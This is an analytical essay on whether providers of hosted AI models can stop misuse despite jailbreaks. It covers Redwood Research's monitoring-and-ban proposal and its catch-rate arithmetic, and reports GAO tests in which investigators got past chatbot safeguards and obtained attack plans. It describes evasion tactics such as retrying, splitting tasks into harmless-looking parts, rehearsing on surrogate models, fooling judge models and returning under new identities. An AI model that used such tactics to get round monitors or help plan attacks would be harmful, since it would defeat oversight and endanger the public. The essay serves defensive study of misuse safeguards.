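# Structural advantages that defenders of deployed AI models hold over attackers

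## How attacking a hosted AI model differs from fooling an image classifier

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most capable language models on their own servers and let customers use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. A model available only in this way is a hosted model, and the organisation that runs it for users is the provider. An open-weight model, by contrast, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Providers train hosted models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a biological weapon, but people keep finding inputs, called jailbreaks, that get the model to help anyway.

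From about 2013, researchers studied attacks on machine-learning models mainly using image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. The defenders in that research nearly always lost, which is one of the main reasons to expect jailbreaks to persist. But they worked under restrictions that do not bind a company running a service, and how much the old results should worry a provider depends on which of those restrictions still apply.

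### One picture, one fixed classifier

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made one for GoogLeNet, a neural network that labels photographs. They shifted a photograph's pixel values by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference between the two pictures, but GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the example with both labels.

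Finding the right shift takes calculus and no luck. Training adjusts a network's parameters θ so as to lower a cost J(θ, x, y), which is large when the network's answer for picture x is far from the true label y. The attacker leaves θ alone and changes x so as to raise the cost. For every pixel, the slope of J shows whether a brighter or a darker value would raise it, and the attacker moves the pixel by a small fixed amount ε in that direction:

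x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

A single backward pass through the network yields all the slopes, so the attack takes little compute. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it works because tiny changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the score can shift by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a larger ε of 0.25 gave one type of network an error rate of 89.4 percent. When they trained that type of network on adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones, the rate fell to 17.9 percent against this attack, which they already knew about.

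Later work turned the experiment into a game with fixed rules. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes much the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences. The attacker receives a randomly drawn picture, may change it within a set limit, and wins if the model mislabels it. The attacker's knowledge varies between papers. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, sometimes with a limit on the number of queries. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends testing against white-box attackers, because a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not follow. Even a black-box test, it says, should not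 rely on the defence's design staying secret, a rule that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century and call Kerckhoffs' principle.

Under these rules, the defender moves first by training and releasing a classifier, which cannot be changed afterward and has to withstand every attack that anyone devises later. A white-box attacker has a copy of the classifier and can experiment on it privately without limit. The defender never sees the failed attempts, so it cannot monitor attackers or block them. A few researchers did propose monitoring the queries sent to a classifier, but this assumes that the attacker has to send them. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the order of moves matters a great deal, because if the attacker had to commit to a method first, the defender could collect samples of what it produces and train a new model on them.

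In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences recently accepted at leading conferences and got round all of them, in most cases leaving the defended classifier no better than an undefended one. Five years later, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still described even robustness to small changes in a picture as largely unsolved.

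The white-box game was a reasonable way to measure worst-case robustness but a poor model of security, as Gilmer and colleagues argued at the time. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make an invisible change to a given picture and found no compelling case. For example, an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The real contests they found, such as spammers against spam filters, are repeated games in which the defender can respond.

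### Five attacker asymmetries

Defenders of image classifiers faced some disadvantages that were not specific to images. An attacker asymmetry is a feature of the contest that favours the attacker regardless of either side's skill. Five such asymmetries matter for hosted models.

The attacker moves last. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, nearly all of which had already withstood adaptive attacks by their own designers. The designers had to imagine what an attacker might try, while Tramèr and colleagues could read each finished defence, including its source code, and design an attack against it.

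The attacker also needs only one success, while the defender has to close every gap. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) illustrates this with an imagined software product that has a million bugs. Paddy, a lone attacker, can spend 1,000 hours a year testing it, while Brian, the defender, has the benefit of 10 million hours of testing. After a year Paddy has found one bug and Brian 100,000, yet the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is only 10 percent. (Anderson's assumed failure rate actually gives Brian 10,000 bugs and a 1 percent chance, which strengthens the point.) Anderson allowed that the defender can sometimes overcome this disadvantage, for example with a single repair that removes a whole class of bugs.

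Retrying costs an attacker little. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A safeguard that stops 999 attempts in 1,000 therefore has about a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts. An attacker with a private copy of the model pays only for computing time. On a hosted model, the attacker pays only for each message, unless the provider also penalizes failed attempts.

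Real attempts are not independent, because the attacker learns from each refusal and can improve the next attempt. Carlini and colleagues describe defences that hid the slopes that attacks like the panda one rely on, but an attacker could recover those slopes from the labels the classifier returned. A chatbot's refusal likewise shows the attacker that one wording failed.

An attacker on a hosted model hides among legitimate users whom the provider must still serve. The classic image-classifier setting had no users, and the closest equivalent was the requirement that the classifier still label ordinary pictures correctly. When someone asks a hosted model how a virus spreads, the question may come from a nursing student or from somebody planning an attack. The provider could prevent misuse by refusing every request, but it would then have nothing to sell. Anderljung and Hazell call this problem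 the Misuse-Use Tradeoff in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*. In their example, a ban on all text about violence also stops people from writing or analysing fiction that refers to it.

### The model as a service

A language model on a provider's servers is one stage in a longer process. A customer opens an account and sends a request, which safeguards check. A common type is the classifier safeguard, which flags or blocks harmful exchanges using either a separate model or a detector that reads the main model's internal activity. The main model then writes an answer, which safeguards may also check before the customer sees it. The provider can log the whole exchange.

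The attacker's task differs too. A jailbreak can be any text and need not resemble an innocent input, which is partly why Rando and colleagues hold that security problems are harder even to define for language models. But an attacker fooling an image classifier needs only a wrong label, while someone who jailbreaks a language model to do damage wants correct, usable content and may need a good deal of it.

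At the stages of this process the provider has five levers, which are powers that the classic defender lacked or, in the case of training, had only in a narrow form:

- Training acts on the model before anyone can use it: the provider can teach it to refuse, and can also leave dangerous subject matter out of the training data.
- Traffic visibility acts at the safeguards and in the log, because every request, including every failed attack, passes through the provider's servers.
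- Access restriction acts at the account, where the provider can ask who a customer is, reserve some abilities for approved customers, and suspend or ban people.
- Updates act on the safeguards and the model at any time after release, since users hold no copy of their own.
- Law acts on the person behind the account, whom the provider can sue or report to the police.

All five appear in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a proposal published in January 2024 by the AI safety research group Redwood Research. Providers now combine several of them. Anthropic's May 2025 report on deployment safeguards listed real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and a rapid-response process among other measures. A more recent example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is the company's first model to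 reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Before the release, OpenAI wrote that it had trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and had added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. It also said that only a group of testers would at first have access for advanced cyber work. Because these accounts come from the companies themselves, they are good evidence that providers use these measures but weak evidence of how well the measures work.

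One difference is that a failed attack on a hosted model can leave a log entry under an account the provider can close, whereas a failed attempt in the image-classifier setting left no trace.

### What would count as winning

People who argue about whether defenders can win often have different goals in mind. The most demanding is that no jailbreak exists, meaning that no text a user could send would get the model to give forbidden help. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, so a single working attack refutes the claim. Classic research on image classifiers pursued a version of this goal, limited to small changes in an image.

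A more modest aim is to accept that jailbreaks may exist but make them hard to find, so that an attacker needs more time, skill or money, or loses more accounts. A provider can estimate this difficulty by paying outsiders to attack the system and recording how long they take. When Anthropic activated stricter protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse in May 2025, its approach was to make the system harder to jailbreak, detect jailbreaks when they occur, and keep improving the defences. The last two are what a company would plan if it expected some attacks to work. Anthropic's report on the decision focused on universal jailbreaks, each of which works across most forbidden requests in a domain.

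A provider can also aim to prevent jailbreaks from leading to serious harm. It can meet this goal even if jailbreaking the model takes little effort, as long as it steps in before the attacker gets enough help to do damage. Security engineers outside AI have long worked this way. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor defends measures such as detection and incident response, which don't remove vulnerabilities but shorten the time a successful intruder has.

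The effort needed to find a jailbreak does not determine how much harm it does. A jailbreak found in five minutes may do no serious harm if the provider bans the user after a few questions, while one that takes a skilled team several months may do a great deal if the team then uses it unnoticed. A published jailbreak therefore shows little by itself beyond the fact that jailbreaks exist. Judging how easy jailbreaks are to find requires knowing how much effort this one took, and judging how dangerous they are requires knowing how far an attacker could have gone with it before the provider reacted. Likewise, a year without a known disaster is poor evidence that a model is hard to jailbreak.

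Optimists and pessimists about defending hosted models both allow for jailbreaks in their arguments. Redwood Research designed its proposal for models no more robust than GPT-4 and Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model. Rando and colleagues are much more pessimistic about defences, but they grant that layered safeguards have clearly protected users from harmful content. They worry that rare successful attacks become more serious as models become more capable. The dispute is therefore mostly about harm, and a large part of it concerns how much an attacker can obtain between the first success and the provider's response.

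## The case that a provider can stop misuse without an unbreakable model

In Redwood Research's January 2024 proposal, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris accepted that users could jailbreak the models of the time into doing almost anything. They argued that a provider could still prevent a catastrophe, because an attacker planning one would need the model's help many times and catching that attacker once would be enough.

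Their main example is a small group of people who want to build a biological weapon but are not top experts and would get stuck without help. A model would be dangerous if it gave this group many hours of advice that human experts would refuse to give. In this scenario, the group has to send at least hundreds of requests, and possibly thousands. Most of the argument depends on this scenario, but Greenblatt, who wrote most of the text, said that he was not a biosecurity expert and did not know whether it was right.

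### The scheme for biology

The provider first removes biology, especially virology and synthetic biology, from the main model's training data, then checks that the model knows little about the subject. If no customer needs help with biology, the provider can stop there. Otherwise it trains a second model on the removed material and offers that model through a separate endpoint (an address to which customers send requests). Most customers never use this endpoint, so the provider can impose conditions there that would drive people away from the main product.

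One condition is that customers prove their identity before they get access, for example with a passport. This makes it hard for one person to hold several accounts, and it lets the police identify a customer. The provider also charges more, perhaps five times the usual price, to discourage unnecessary use and pay for the remaining safeguards. The biology model is trained to refuse questions about bioterrorism, but it only has to refuse about as reliably as GPT-4 or Claude 2 did. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought this training was somewhat useful but not very important.

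A set of deliberately varied automated monitors then checks the traffic. One might use a weaker model than the one that answers customers, and another an equally capable model. Some might receive only the question, only the answer, or a version with random parts removed or paraphrased. A wording that gets past one monitor may then fail against the next, but a monitor that receives less of the text is also worse at detecting misuse. Monitors can consider a customer's earlier requests and stated reason for wanting access, and they check for attempted jailbreaks as well as bioterrorism.

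Human specialists read the requests that the monitors rate as most suspicious, perhaps 1 percent of the total. They might also read a random sample that includes at least a few requests from every customer. When they find evidence of bioterrorism, the provider bans the customer permanently, refers the case to the FBI and considers a lawsuit. It might also temporarily ban the customer's close associates. An attempted jailbreak is enough for a permanent ban even if the reviewers find no sign of bioterrorism.

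### Why attackers must not get to practise

The scheme works only if the provider bans people even for failed jailbreaks, though this seems harsh. Researchers broke so many image-classifier defences partly because they could attack a private copy until something worked. Someone attacking the biology endpoint has to practise on the real system, where any attempt may lose them an account they cannot easily replace.

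The monitors can also send a suspicious request to a reviewer without blocking it, while the model answers as usual. The attacker may then not learn that the disguise failed until the ban arrives, when it is too late to adjust the wording. The scheme therefore weakens two of the attacker's advantages, because each retry risks a ban and the attacker learns less from each failure.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris also considered adding blocking to human review. A provider that can afford human review of only the most suspicious 0.2 percent of requests might refuse the top 2 percent, or pass them to a model too weak to help much. This prevents some harm immediately, but the attacker learns from each refusal that a particular wording failed. To counter this, they suggested finding and banning customers who seem to be working by trial and error.

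An attacker can also prepare for an attack on a hosted model by rehearsing on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls. Greenblatt and Shlegeris allowed for this in their proposed test, which could refute the central claim. The provider pays a red team, including experts in both biology and language models, to attack the system. The team knows the general design, though not necessarily the unpublished details, and may build a mock-up from open models to practise on. The safeguards pass if the team cannot send a moderate number of varied bioterrorism requests, such as 50, without a very high probability of being caught. Greenblatt and Shlegeris wanted several teams to try.

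### The arithmetic of repeated detection

Suppose that specialists can review 0.1 percent of the requests to the biology endpoint. Nearly all requests are harmless, so this amounts to a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, meaning that the monitors wrongly flag one harmless request in 1,000. Suppose also that at this setting they flag a competent attacker's harmful request with a probability p of only 5 percent, and that the attacker needs n = 100 such requests. If the chances are independent, the probability of catching the attacker before the end is

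1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

or 99.4 percent. This is the earlier formula for repeated attempts, except that here the attacker is the one who has to be lucky every time. The monitors miss 19 harmful requests out of 20, yet half of all attackers would be caught by their fourteenth.

The result is very sensitive to both numbers:

| Harmful requests needed | Chance of catching the attacker if p = 5% | Chance if p = 1% |
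|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% |

The calculation also assumes that reviewers always recognise a harmful request that the monitors flag. If reviewers wrongly clear half of them, p falls to 2.5 percent and the chance of catching the attacker falls to 92 percent. Review also has to be quick, because an attacker might send all 100 requests in an afternoon. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggested pausing any customer with many requests awaiting review. A late discovery may still be useful if the attacker has months of laboratory work left.

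The formula understates the importance of identity checks, because the 99.4 percent figure applies only if the first ban ends the attempt. If monitors catch 5 percent of requests, an attacker who makes 100 requests and can open a new account after each ban would lose about five accounts and still get all the help they wanted.

There may also be many attackers, an objection Greenblatt and Shlegeris raised themselves, using the example of more than 200 people. If 200 people try independently and each has a 0.6 percent chance of getting through, about 1.2 of them will succeed on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 70 percent. Greenblatt and Shlegeris replied that the provider would respond while the attempts were going on. They proposed that if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the provider's models, the provider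 must either close the endpoint or make its monitoring substantially more reliable.

By their numbers, the rule helps a great deal. If the attackers come one after another, there is only about a 2 percent chance that any gets through before the provider has caught four. If all 200 start at once, the monitors should flag about ten on their first request, so the provider would be warned well before anyone finished.

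But a rule that counts FBI investigations cannot work unless the provider reports people to the FBI. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons and poisons in the year or so from summer 2025, and that some received step-by-step guides. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, citing the same investigation, reports that OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the police. Many of these users may have been curious or joking, and asking one question is far from making a weapon. Still, bans without reports to the police would not have counted towards the limit of three investigations.

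### When the chances are not independent

The step from 5 percent to 99.4 percent is valid only if each request gives the monitors an independent chance to catch the attacker. If one disguise fools all the monitors every time, the provider is no more likely to catch the attacker in 100 requests than in one.

An average catch rate can hide this problem. Suppose half of all attackers can disguise their requests perfectly, and the monitors catch 10 percent of the other half's requests. If everyone sends the same number of requests, the monitors still catch 5 percent overall, but about half the attackers now get through. In the extreme case, the monitors catch one attacker in 20 on the first request and never catch the rest, so the chance of stopping a given attacker is 5 percent however many requests they send. A provider that measured only the share of harmful requests its monitors flag could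 not tell these situations apart. This is a good reason to test the system as Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed, by having the same team attempt a long series of requests.

The design includes some protection against a perfect disguise. Using different monitors and randomly altering the text should make such a disguise harder to find, and random human review doesn't depend on the monitors. If specialists read a random 1 percent of requests and recognise the harmful ones they read, they have a 63 percent chance of catching someone who sends 100 harmful requests. If they can read only 0.1 percent, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

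A disguise that spreads from one attacker to the next is worse. All 200 people in the example might then get through, and the three-investigations rule would never apply because the provider would have caught nobody. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, addressed this possibility in a more formal version of the argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Theirs concerns novices with less than $30,000, and it asks how much time the safeguards cost an attacker instead of asking only whether the provider catches them. Their central equation is

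p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, someone who gets Q harmful requests answered per day needs r/Q days for r requests, and p_pre is their chance of success after that long. Safeguards add E(r) days, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success (now written p_post) later. For example, at five requests a day, 100 requests take 20 days. Five bans that each take four days to get round would raise the total to 40 days. Some people will give up before then, and the calculation estimates how many from experts' judgements of how long such people would persist. Clymer and colleagues would measure the delay from bans separately, by having a second red team try to get past the identity checks.

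One paper simulated a shared universal jailbreak that suddenly made every safeguard useless. With the example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because novices still needed time to carry out the misuse. A provider that had promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would have acted in time. The paper describes the simulation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so the three months is not a forecast. The simulation does illustrate that even a complete failure of the safeguards need not be a disaster if harm builds up slowly and the provider finds out about the failure.

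### Harms that need few requests, and harms that need very many

Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledged that a model might instead help by occasionally giving a very good answer, such as a strong idea or a pointer to exactly the right source. In that case, between 1 and 30 requests could be dangerous. Greenblatt doubted that this kind of help would matter much for bioterrorism but said it could be a crux. If an attacker needs only ten requests, the monitors have to catch 40 percent of them, rather than 5 percent, to reach the same 99.4 percent. Clymer and colleagues likewise found their safety case hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm.

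OpenAI has set itself a standard much closer to perfection. Futurism quotes the company's Heidecke as saying in June 2025 that 99 percent reliability would not be enough for models that might help with biological weapons. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), he says that human monitoring and enforcement must catch what automated detection misses before any harm results. Near perfection makes sense if a single answer could do great damage, but a 5 percent catch rate can be enough if an attacker needs hundreds of answers. As models improve, each answer may contain more of what an attacker needs, which would give monitors fewer chances to catch the attacker even if the monitors are as good as before.

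Fine-tuning poses another problem, because customers who train a model further on their own data might add knowledge that the monitors lack. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggested allowing fine-tuning only under large corporate contracts. They also said their approach does nothing about open-weight models, because the provider has no traffic to monitor and no account to close.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris have a different plan for cybercrime. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for a living, so unless models become far better than humans, the main danger is that they make this labour much cheaper. Greenblatt and Shlegeris guessed that keeping damages below $100 million might only require keeping the number of cybercrime requests below about 100,000, which is $1,000 of damage per request. The provider could therefore let many requests through and still meet this goal.

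The provider's defense would also have to work with weaker tools, because programming is too central to the main model to move to a separate endpoint and the provider may be unable to ask every customer for identification. Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed running cheap monitors on all traffic, running more expensive ones on a sample and on anything suspicious, and having people read perhaps 0.01 percent of the traffic. Even if bans fail because people return under new names, the provider can estimate the total amount of cybercrime and start requiring identification once the damage gets too high. Greenblatt and Shlegeris conceded that privacy concerns could block all this.

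The cybercrime plan is more outdated than the biology plan. It assumes that a model gives hackers cheap labour, but a model at GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" level can break into well-protected systems with little human guidance. If OpenAI's rating is accurate, a few successful sessions could do a lot of damage, and the allowance of 100,000 requests would be far too high.

### O'Gara's objection about cost

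The proposal began as a response to an essay by Aidan O'Gara, who had argued for more research on making models robust to attack. O'Gara liked the proposal but pointed out that it still relied on automated monitors. If attackers can fool the monitors, he argued, the provider must either pay people to read far more of the traffic or miss more misuse.

As a worst case, he calculated the cost of having people read every request. Suppose a ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 300 requests, and a reviewer spends 15 seconds on each. Reviewing them would take 75 minutes a month, which costs $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15 an hour. For a service the size of Google Search, which handles about 3 trillion searches a year, he estimated that review at one cent per search would cost $30 billion a year, or about two-thirds of his rough figure for the search business's profit.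 He thought a cautious company might pay this but others would resist. Monitors that could reliably discard 99 percent of requests as safe would cut the cost by 99 percent, but published attacks often evade detection systems in half or even all of their attempts.

Greenblatt agreed that more robust monitors would help considerably, but denied that the plan needed them. He cited the calculation above, in which reviewers read one request in 1,000 and the monitors catch one harmful request in 20, yet the provider still stops 99.4 percent of attackers. He also expected that the high success rates in published attacks came from attackers who could keep trying and did not face a varied set of monitors.

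Greenblatt's answer on cost seems right for the biology endpoint, though human review there would not be cheap. If one request in 1,000 goes to human review, O'Gara's subscriber generates about one review every three months. If a specialist who costs $100 an hour spends ten minutes on each, review costs $5 per customer per month, nearly as much as O'Gara's lowest estimate for reading everything. A service with a higher price could afford that, but it is harder to justify for a free chatbot.

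O'Gara replied that attackers had done about as well against models such as Claude that combined several defences. He added that, as far as he knew, Claude did not ban people for trying, so nobody had tested that part of the plan. He expected bans to help a lot and thought existing models could probably reach the 5 percent catch rate. He still worried about future models, particularly those that accept images, where attacks might get past monitors more than 95 percent of the time. If 99 percent of attacks got past, the chance of catching someone over 100 requests would drop to 63 percent. Greenblatt thought this was less of a threat in biology, because a monitor can usually judge the model's written answer without the image.

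### What providers have adopted

Providers have since built many parts of the scheme. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, from June 2025, describes monitors that run constantly on the company's most capable models, human review where needed, account suspensions, and reports to the police in egregious cases. NTI's *Risky Business* describes similar measures for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, plus a rapid-response effort that includes watching social media for new weaknesses. Greenblatt and Shlegeris had suggested a similar system that reads jailbreaking forums and retrains the monitors on what it finds. But OpenAI's monitors block answers that look unsafe, which gives attackers some of the feedback that the 2024 scheme was meant to deny them.

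The closest match to the separate biology endpoint is GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI released to approved organisations in June 2026. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), applicants must show that they do legitimate research and can control who uses the model. OpenAI calls this vetting the "primary safeguard". It trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although the model should still refuse malicious requests related to weapons. No automated monitor blocks answers in real time. OpenAI uses classifiers, account-level signals and specialist review to find misuse, and can then withdraw access. One large difference from the separate endpoint is that the general model, GPT-5.5, kept its knowledge of biology, and OpenAI also treats it as highly capable in that field.

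Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 gives some idea of how such measures work in practice. In one case, described in Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Classifiers blocked the researcher from using Anthropic's stronger models, similar to Greenblatt and Shlegeris's proposal to send suspicious requests to a weaker model. The company judged that Claude had given only limited help, but the researcher still exchanged far more messages than the 100 in the calculation. In another case, a banned operator regained access with new identities.

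The report also shows why a reviewer may not recognise every harmful request. Anthropic banned the users in all five of its biology cases, but CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* notes that these users were working scientists and that the company could not say they intended harm.

Practice seems to differ most from the proposal on police referrals. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would refer anyone whose requests showed evidence of bioterrorism, whereas OpenAI says it reports conversations when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports the company's claim that it made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but OpenAI gave no breakdown, so it is unclear whether any concerned biology. The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card also contains nothing like the three-investigations rule. OpenAI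 reserves the right to cut off a customer, but sets no number of incidents after which it would withdraw the model from everyone.

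## The case that attackers keep the advantage

Greenblatt and Shlegeris conceded that attackers would find jailbreaks, then argued that a provider could catch the people who used them. Sceptics doubt that a provider can know how well its safeguards work. They can also point to tests in which outsiders got what they wanted from commercial chatbots after the safeguards had reacted.

### Why text may be harder to defend than pictures

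Rando and three colleagues argued in February 2025 that the move from image classifiers to language models had made the defender's problem worse. They warned that another decade of research might bring no meaningful progress. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had spent years breaking defences for image classifiers.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as a failure, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Mistakes in labelling images are easier to recognise, since anyone can see that "gibbon" is the wrong label for a panda. Early studies of jailbreaks searched the model's answers for set phrases. Researchers now usually use another language model as the judge, which creates new errors. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing harmful. An attack that works on the model may also work on the judge, which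 then records the attack as a failure. If a defence filters answers with the same judge that later grades it, it gets a perfect score whatever it lets through. Human judges without expertise can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would produce one.

Attackers also have more freedom against language models than against image classifiers. Research on image classifiers limited how much an attacker could change a picture, typically to 8 steps out of 255 for each pixel. Jailbreaks have no equivalent limit, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever text led to it. The image limit was artificial, but it let researchers compare defences on the same small problem and, for some classifiers, prove that no change within the limit would alter the label. Rando and colleagues saw little hope of anything similar for language models. Defenders instead train a model against known attacks,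 add classifiers, or alter the input at random, and none of these methods gives a precise guarantee.

Testing is also harder, for a related reason. With images, the slopes described earlier let a computer find stronger attacks than a person could. Text consists of separate words, so an attacker can't nudge a sentence slightly in the direction of a slope. In early 2025 people still produced the strongest jailbreaks, so defenders could not automatically generate the worst attacks to train against or to test the model with. Outside testers also had to deal with providers changing their systems without announcing it, so tests a month apart may involve different systems.

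In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published that October, Carlini, Tramèr and others broke a dozen recent defences for language models with attacks tailored to each design. Most of these defences had looked strong in their designers' own tests.

Rando and colleagues considered several replies. Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a classifier has to output "cat" for cats and not for dogs, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain content altogether. But the same knowledge can take many forms, and an attacker can use decomposition, splitting a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless. Others note that each generation of models has been harder to attack. Rando and colleagues thought this was probably true of typical attacks, but saw hardly any improvement against the worst ones.

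Much of this argument concerns the difficulty of studying defences rather than building them. Unannounced updates make it harder for researchers to repeat experiments, but also for attackers to reuse jailbreaks. A provider doesn't need a formal definition of harm to ban someone who is plainly asking for help with a weapon.

The point about measurement does matter for Redwood Research's plan, though, because the plan depends heavily on the monitors' catch rate. A test against weak attacks might give the same results for monitors that catch 5 percent of harmful requests as for monitors that catch only 1 percent. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would hire expert red teams to tell them apart, but the skill of the attackers the provider can hire limits how much such a test can reveal.

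### The government's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested whether four chatbots would help plan an attack. GAO made the results public that November in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

GAO picked the four most used platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After consulting experts, it chose two scenarios, one involving an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties and the other an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. The investigators posed as ordinary users, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*.

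Safeguards on all four platforms responded, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators bypassed them using techniques that GAO describes as common, and obtained usable information from every platform in less than 12 hours. GAO did not disclose its prompts or techniques, or which platform produced which plan.

GAO investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who also helped them decide what they could verify safely. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that experts confirmed the explosives would detonate and the attacks on the grid would have an effect. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* notes mistakes in the plans, including a wrong date and inaccurate maps, and adds that investigators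 did not test every instruction. GAO called the plans "largely viable" but did not claim that a real attack would have succeeded.

All four companies said that they had improved their products since the tests. Their other replies varied:

- Anthropic said that it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any one of them can fail. It objected that GAO had not measured how much the chatbots added to what a person could do without them.
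- Google pointed out that the tests involved earlier models.
- OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. It repeated the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said that Astra refused the ones that had led to three responses it considered breaches of its policies. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this.
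- SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that it treats paid American accounts, the kind GAO used, as less risky than free or foreign ones. That is a weak defence, since a real attacker could pay for an account too.

Anthropic's objection is serious. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new and said that the chatbots had turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. But it did not ask a comparison group to do the same task with a search engine, so nobody knows how much time the chatbots saved. GAO agreed that a comparison would be useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO also accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not rank the platforms. The investigators had assembled the plans partly from outside sources and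 their own experience.

The tests are better evidence about how providers respond to suspicious behaviour. FedScoop reports that Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of technology and cybersecurity, described discussing more than 300 prompts with one company, whose representatives said that about a third had produced refusals and another third something less harmful than the investigators asked for. They seem to have meant this as a defence of the safeguards. But it also means that the system refused about 100 requests from people planning an attack, who still got what they wanted. IBTimes UK reports that one platform suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether this was deliberate.

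The chance of banning an attacker depends on which requests a provider acts on. If OpenAI's monitors had a 5 percent chance of catching the user at each of the three bad responses in its count, and at no other point, they would have banned the user about 14 percent of the time. If they had the same chance at each refused request, with around 100 refusals, a ban would have been almost certain.

However, the tests did not try out Greenblatt and Shlegeris's plan, because the investigators used ordinary products without the passport checks, specialist reviewers and permanent bans for failed attempts that the biology scheme requires. The plan's supporters can argue that GAO showed what happens without those measures. Sceptics can answer that GAO tested four of the world's most widely used chatbots more than two years after the proposal, and that none of the companies stopped the investigators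 in time.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked how long its specialists need to break a system's safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes two years of this work, much of it done with the companies that build the systems. Davies's team looks for universal jailbreaks, and by then it had broken the safeguards of every system it had tried to test.

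The team needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, for another released six months later. Davies said he would have been very happy to hear of such a result six months earlier.

This may not be a general trend. The comparison involves only two models, and the team broke the earlier one with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes did not include time spent developing an attack. Davies himself called time a rough measure. The time needed also varied widely among models available at the same time, from about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models to about five hours for others'. A single model could take five hours to break for a narrow set of biological requests but only 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request.

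That last difference helps explain why people disagree about how secure these models are. A company can truthfully report strong protection against biological misuse even when someone has posted an easy jailbreak for another subject. The difference may also help explain GAO's results, since neither of GAO's scenarios involved biology.

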